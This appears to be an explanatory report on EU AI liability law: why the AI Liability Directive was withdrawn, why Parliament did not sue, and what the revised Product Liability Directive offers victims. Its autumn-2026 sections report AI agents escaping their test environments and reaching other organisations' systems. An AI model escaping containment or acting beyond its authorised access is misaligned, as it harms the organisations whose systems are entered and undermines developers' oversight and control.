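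On 20 May the Internal Market Committee rejected the directive by 32 votes to 15, Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"* reported. In its opinion, the committee called the proposal redundant after the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. It also criticised the lack of market data and the Commission's reliance on hypothetical scenarios, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*. The committee asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting the text.

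The committee's coordinators had agreed in February only to keep working for the time being, not to endorse the proposal, so the change three months later was less of a reversal than it appeared. In practice, continuing meant finishing Kosma Złotowski's opinion, and his January draft already recommended rejection. Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, directive on artificial intelligence liability given fragile reprieve* noted in March that it was odd for the member in charge of this work to strongly oppose keeping the proposal.

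The committee probably had a majority against the directive from the start. Conservative, liberal and Patriots members had criticised it in January, and Schwab had spoken against it on the day of the coordinators' decision. The EPP leadership's instruction made rejection more certain. The committee's opinion was only advisory, but the Commission had said it was waiting for Parliament's view, and the only formal view it received from a committee was a request to reject the directive.

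### The formal withdrawal

The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July, within its own six-month deadline, and the notice appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October. The Commission referred readers back to its February work programme, which had briefly explained its reasons.

On 22 July, the Social Democrat Tiemo Wölken announced legal action against the Commission over its lack of transparency, after asking several times for documents about the withdrawals of the AI Liability Directive and the patents proposal, according to Agence Europe's *Tiemo Wölken takes European Commission to court over withdrawal of 'AILD' Directive*.

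The Commission did not withdraw every proposal it had said it would. Its October list of withdrawals is shorter than the February list and does not include the 2008 proposal on equal treatment, which had been blocked. Deadlock alone was therefore not enough to get a proposal withdrawn.

### Why Parliament did not sue

Parliament's last option was to ask the EU Court of Justice to annul the withdrawal. The leading precedent is *Council v Commission* (2015), case C-409/13. The Commission had proposed a general law on emergency loans to countries outside the EU, under which it would approve each loan itself. Parliament and the Council agreed instead that each loan should require its own law. The Commission withdrew the proposal in May 2013, and the Council sued with the support of ten governments.

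The Court ruled against the Council. It held that the Commission may withdraw a proposal until the Council acts on it, but that this power is not a veto over legislation. The Commission must cooperate sincerely with Parliament and the Council, give them its reasons and, if they challenge the withdrawal, support those reasons with "cogent evidence or arguments". In the loans case, the Commission had good grounds because the planned change would have defeated the proposal's purpose of making decisions faster.

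In *Curtailing the Commission's right to withdraw*, Ankersmit (2015) thought that the ruling prevented the Commission from withdrawing a proposal merely because it disliked some amendments. But he also noted that the Court had required little explanation. The Commission's letter had given no substantive reason, and the Court accepted what Commission officials had said in earlier meetings.

The ruling did not settle whether "no foreseeable agreement" is a good enough reason to withdraw a proposal. Parliament could have argued that the Commission was guessing, because lawmakers had deliberately waited for the AI Act and had barely begun work on the directive. The Commission could have cited the governments' objections and the committee's 32 votes for rejection. Even the Council, which argued in the loans case that the power to withdraw should be narrowly limited, accepted withdrawals where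 a long lack of progress pointed to failure. Frattone expected the Court to uphold the withdrawal unless the Commission had failed to justify it adequately. A court victory for Parliament would also have achieved little by itself, because the directive would have returned to the same reluctant Council and divided Parliament.

On 3 December 2025 the Legal Affairs Committee voted 20 to 2, with one abstention, to recommend not suing, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025). It voted behind closed doors, and the minutes do not list individual votes on this item. Voss attended that day, but how he voted is not public.

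Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* that firm opposition from the centre-right was decisive, and that progressive members gave up to avoid harming their case in another lawsuit. The lopsided result therefore does not mean that 20 members approved of the withdrawal.

That lawsuit was almost certainly the one over standard-essential patents, which cover technology that products need to use standards such as 5G or Wi-Fi. In the same decision, and for the same stated reason, the Commission had withdrawn a proposal to regulate the licensing of these patents. A month earlier the Legal Affairs Committee had voted to challenge that withdrawal, and Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, filed the case on 14 November to meet the deadline. On 25 November the full Parliament voted by 334 to 294, with 11 abstentions, to continue the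 case, according to ip fray's *334-294 majority of European Parliament votes to sue Commission*. EPP members voted against continuing it by 119 to 30.

Parliament had a much better case for challenging the withdrawal of the patent proposal than that of the AI Liability Directive. It had adopted its position on the patent proposal in February 2024, by 454 votes to 83, so it could argue that the Commission had cut short real legislative work. It had no position on AI liability, and the only committee to give an opinion agreed with the Commission that the text should be withdrawn. Preiss (2025), in *SEP Regulation court clash will test EU Commission's right to withdraw bills*, noted that the Court might join the two cases if Parliament brought both. The weaker AI liability case could then have damaged the patent case. The majority for suing over patents was also narrow, so progressive members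 had little reason to start a second fight with the EPP.

In the patents case, C-727/25, Parliament argues that the Commission ended the legislative process prematurely and "without legitimate grounds" and failed to cooperate sincerely (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 14 November 2025*, 2026). Preiss expected the dispute to last several years, and no judgment had appeared by early December 2026. A ruling for Parliament could make it harder for the Commission to withdraw proposals in future, but it would not revive the AI Liability Directive, because Parliament has asked the Court to annul only the withdrawal of the patents proposal.

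## What can people harmed by AI rely on now, and should the rules return?

In the EU, someone harmed by AI can sue the manufacturer under product liability law, or sue whoever was at fault under national law. Product liability will cover much more from 9 December 2026, when the revised Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software is a product. The revised directive will make it easier to claim for injuries, damaged belongings and lost data. It won't help people who have only lost money or suffered discrimination, and much of the dispute over new AI liability rules is about them.

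### A patchy start

The new rules cover products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The directive originally gave the date as 9 December, but a corrigendum changed it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products, including most AI systems now in use, stay under the 1985 rules.

However, a substantial modification can turn an old product into a new one. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can be one. Unless product safety law sets another test, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and increase or change the danger. Courts will have to decide which new versions of a chatbot or a driving system count as new products.

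Member states also have to write the directive into national law. By August 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Reed Smith counted twelve more countries with draft laws, another seven at an early stage, and five with no known progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot apply the directive itself against a private company.

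### Who is liable

The manufacturer of a defective product is strictly liable. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells somebody else's system under its own name. If defective software is a component of a machine, the victim can claim the whole loss from either the software company or the machine's manufacturer.

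When the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, she can sue the firm that stores and dispatches the product. A distributor is liable only if she cannot identify any of these firms in the EU and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. Contracts and national caps cannot reduce her compensation, but her negligence can, for example if she ignored a safety update.

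A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a system's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, or mere information, such as the content of an e-book. So it is unclear how courts will treat harmful advice from a chatbot, which is software that produces information.

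### How a victim proves her claim

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once she has sued and shown that her claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence. The limits on disclosure are similar to those in Article 3 of the AI Liability Directive, but the duty covers all products, not only high-risk AI. Courts can also order a company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which partly answers Philipp Hacker's complaint that laypeople cannot use technical documentation.

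The revised directive gives her no right to obtain evidence before she sues, or to obtain it from firms outside the lawsuit. She has those rights only if national law provides them. The withdrawn proposal would have helped her more on this point.

The court presumes a defect in any of these cases:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage.
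- She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

After she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

Another presumption is likely to matter more for AI. If proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosure, particularly because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. She does not have to explain how the system works or prove that her difficulties are excessive. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions, but they are still more generous to claimants than Article 4 of the AI Liability Directive, which covered only the link between a fault and the AI's output.

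A breach of the AI Act can also lead a court to presume a defect, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*. This will help little at first with high-risk systems, because lawmakers have postponed the relevant duties. Later it could narrow the gap Hacker found for companies that keep no records, because a court presumes a defect if a product lacks legally required logging functions.

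The Product Liability Directive generally forbids stricter or milder national rules, but the national versions already differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith thought courts might have to decide whether the directive allows this. In *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) also found differences over disclosure. Denmark's bill lets courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, whereas Finland's lets them decide only how the company presents evidence it already has.

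### Defects nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. Knowledge gained while the manufacturer still controls the product can also count, and being able to supply updates is a form of control. A software company may therefore lose this defence if researchers publish a flaw after the sale and the company does not fix it.

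This defence could matter a great deal for AI because developers often cannot predict how a system will behave in an unusual situation. But the European Parliament and Council wrote in recital 32 that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A developer might know that its system will sometimes fail but be unable to find the particular failure that injured someone. Courts will have to decide whether that general knowledge defeats the defence.

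Countries may keep existing rules that exclude the defence, and may add exclusions for specific types of product if they justify them. Finland plans to keep its exclusion. Freeman and colleagues reported that Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands and several other countries are keeping the defence, sometimes with exceptions.

Manufacturers can also normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within their control.

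### A broken wrist and a refused loan

Suppose the self-employed decorator from the credit-scoring example gets her loan, but a delivery robot knocks her down before she can start work on the hotel. She breaks her wrist and loses the €30,000 contract. The robot also crushes her phone, which she uses for work and at home, and a paint sprayer she uses only for work.

She can sue the robot's manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. If the robot drove into her on a clear pavement, the court may well find an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. A broken wrist is a typical result of such a collision, so she should have little trouble showing that the defect caused her injury. The manufacturer must compensate her for medical costs, the phone and the income she lost because of the injury. The directive does not require it to pay for the sprayer, because she used the sprayer exclusively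 for work.

If she loses the same contract because of a faulty score, she gets nothing under the directive. The scoring software is a product and the software company is its manufacturer, but her loss does not follow from an injury, damaged property or destroyed data. She cannot use the directive's disclosure rule or presumptions either.

| What she loses | Revised Product Liability Directive | Other possible claims |
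|---|---|---|
| Health, and income lost through injury | Covered, including medically recognised psychological harm | National fault-based or strict liability |
| A phone used for work and at home | Covered | National liability law |
| A sprayer used only for work | Not covered | National liability law |
| Private photos that software deletes | Covered if the deletion causes a material loss; a free backup may mean there is none | National liability law or contract |
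| Customer files that software deletes | Not covered | National liability law or contract |
| A contract lost through a refused loan | Not covered | Fault-based liability, where it covers pure economic loss |
| A job lost through a discriminatory hiring system | Not covered | Anti-discrimination law or fault-based liability |

The exclusion of pure economic loss will become more important as people let AI systems spend money for them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) pointed out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people, but not for lost money. It cited JPMorgan as a company that leaves customers to bear an agent's losses.

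### What national law adds

The revised directive leaves other claims intact. The decorator can sue the company that operates the robot under national fault-based liability, although the directive does not make that company liable merely for using it. She can also sue the bank or the software company over the loan. Pure economic loss is harder to recover in some countries than in others. French law in principle treats it like any other loss, while German law generally allows compensation only in particular situations, such as when someone breaches a law meant to protect the victim.

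She also has to prove fault and a causal link under ordinary national rules, and her access to evidence still depends on where she lives. People can also claim compensation for breaches of EU data protection law, but an unfair or mistaken loan decision does not necessarily breach it.

Fines under the AI Act cannot fill this gap. According to Soares, the Social Democrat Brando Benifei argued that they can punish an infringement without compensating its victims. A regulator's findings might give a claimant useful evidence, but she would still need a liability rule that entitles her to compensation.

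There is a gap, but it is narrower than some supporters of further rules suggest. Most people physically injured by AI will have a good claim once the new rules apply. People who lose money or face discrimination often have a legal right to compensation but little means of proving their case, and nobody has shown how many people are in this position. The withdrawn directive would have made proof easier without creating any new right to compensation.

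### The case for strict liability

On 24 July 2025, eight days after the Commission approved the withdrawal, Parliament published *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study requested by its Legal Affairs Committee. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*, the study concluded that neither the revised Product Liability Directive nor the AI Liability Directive dealt adequately with the particular risks of high-risk AI. Bertolini, a professor of private law, proposed a strict liability regime for these systems with a "single responsible operator", on grounds of legal certainty, efficiency and harmonisation.

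If a single operator were strictly liable, victims would not have to search for the right defendant or prove fault, and companies would know in advance who has to pay. This would help the decorator more than any presumption in the withdrawn proposal, provided that the new law covered pure economic loss.

The Commission's earlier worry that higher liability risks would hamper innovation also applies to this plan, as does Hacker's objection to strict liability for credit scoring. A law would have to separate wrongful refusals of credit from justified ones, which would bring back much of the argument about fault. The AI Act's high-risk category is also an awkward boundary because it includes hiring and credit scoring but leaves out many general-purpose agents, which can do serious damage.

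The proposal would face political difficulties as well, because governments that resisted a rebuttable presumption are unlikely to welcome strict liability.

### Would common rules make AI easier to insure?

Axel Voss's complaint about 27 national liability laws also applies to insurance. To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate how often claims will succeed and how much they will cost. If the rules on fault, proof and recoverable losses differ from country to country, it needs a separate estimate for each, and it has few past AI claims to work from. It may then charge more or exclude AI from coverage, which hurts small firms most and leaves victims with defendants who cannot pay.

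This is plausible, but it is a weak argument for the withdrawn directive, which Insurance Europe opposed and which would have left most of those differences in place. A single regulation would address the legal differences but could not supply the missing data on AI claims. The revised Product Liability Directive requires the Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance by December 2030, which will provide some evidence.

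### The case for waiting

Opponents of new rules want to see first how courts apply the existing ones. The revised directive's presumptions are new, and judges may interpret "excessive difficulties" generously for people harmed by AI. Countries must publish final judgments of their higher courts under the directive, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. In a few years lawmakers could then legislate for problems that have occurred, rather than for the hypothetical cases that the Internal Market Committee criticised.

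Some people who oppose other AI regulation also trust product liability. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, who advises the US president on technology, thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. He objected to an approval process that would replace product liability.

Waiting is sensible for physical injuries, since the new rules have not yet had time to work. It makes less sense for refused loans and discrimination, which the revised directive does not cover. The new database will contain no judgments on those claims, so even after ten years it could not show whether victims were winning them. Lawmakers who want evidence before acting would need to collect it elsewhere, for example from complaints to consumer bodies and equality authorities.

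### The dispute of autumn 2026

The argument revived in 2026 after AI agents escaped their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that Benifei, Voss and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak were among the members of Parliament who saw gaps in the law. But Jahangir also reports that technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen repeatedly said at a Dublin summit that year that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

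Members of Parliament called for reviving the directive in parliamentary question E-10-2026-003743. Benifei argued for its revival in an October interview, saying that the withdrawal had left victims with the old difficulties of proving fault and causation, which are worse when an AI system makes decisions autonomously.

On 22 October Parliament debated international rules for AI, with much of the discussion about liability. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the law back. Van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, saying everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. She wanted a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

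Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who had helped lead Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, said the Greens and Social Democrats were living on "a completely different planet". She argued that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that Europe had to lead in developing AI if it wanted to shape global rules. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, again blamed the Council's reluctance. In Soares's paraphrase, he said the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive covered "certain aspects" of liability.

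Neither side described the law quite accurately. If defective AI software injures someone, EU law will soon treat its manufacturer much like the manufacturer of a phone charger. Van Sparrentak's comparison is therefore more accurate for systems still being tested and for losses that a charger would not cause. Kokalari's rulebook consists mainly of duties and penalties, and some of its main duties do not apply yet.

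Voss proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing of AI systems before they enter the market, notification of incidents and liability requirements. The regime could reach developers outside Europe, but it would need the agreement of countries such as the United States and China, so it offers little to anyone harmed in the next few years. Stanciuc reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

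The Commission has so far turned to enforcement. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December. Even if the investigations end in fines, the organisations whose systems the agents entered would have to sue separately for their losses.

### Harm done during testing

The revised Product Liability Directive will rarely help in such cases. Companies cannot claim under it, and the manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A person could argue that a commercial test in the EU was the system's first use and therefore put it into service, but that argument would not work for a test conducted outside the EU.

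The AI Liability Directive as drafted would probably have covered harm caused by an AI system during testing, because it did not require the system to be on the market. Both companies and individuals could have brought claims under it.

The directive would not have helped them much, however. Article 3 allowed disclosure orders only for high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent being tested would often not qualify. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so a claimant might have had to find a duty of care elsewhere, such as in national law. Article 4 could have let a court presume that poor containment led to the break-in if the claimant proved that the containment breached the developer's duty and the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove. But that link may be fairly obvious once an agent has escaped. It would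 be harder to find out what precautions the developer took and show that they were inadequate, and for that the claimant would have needed the developer's records.
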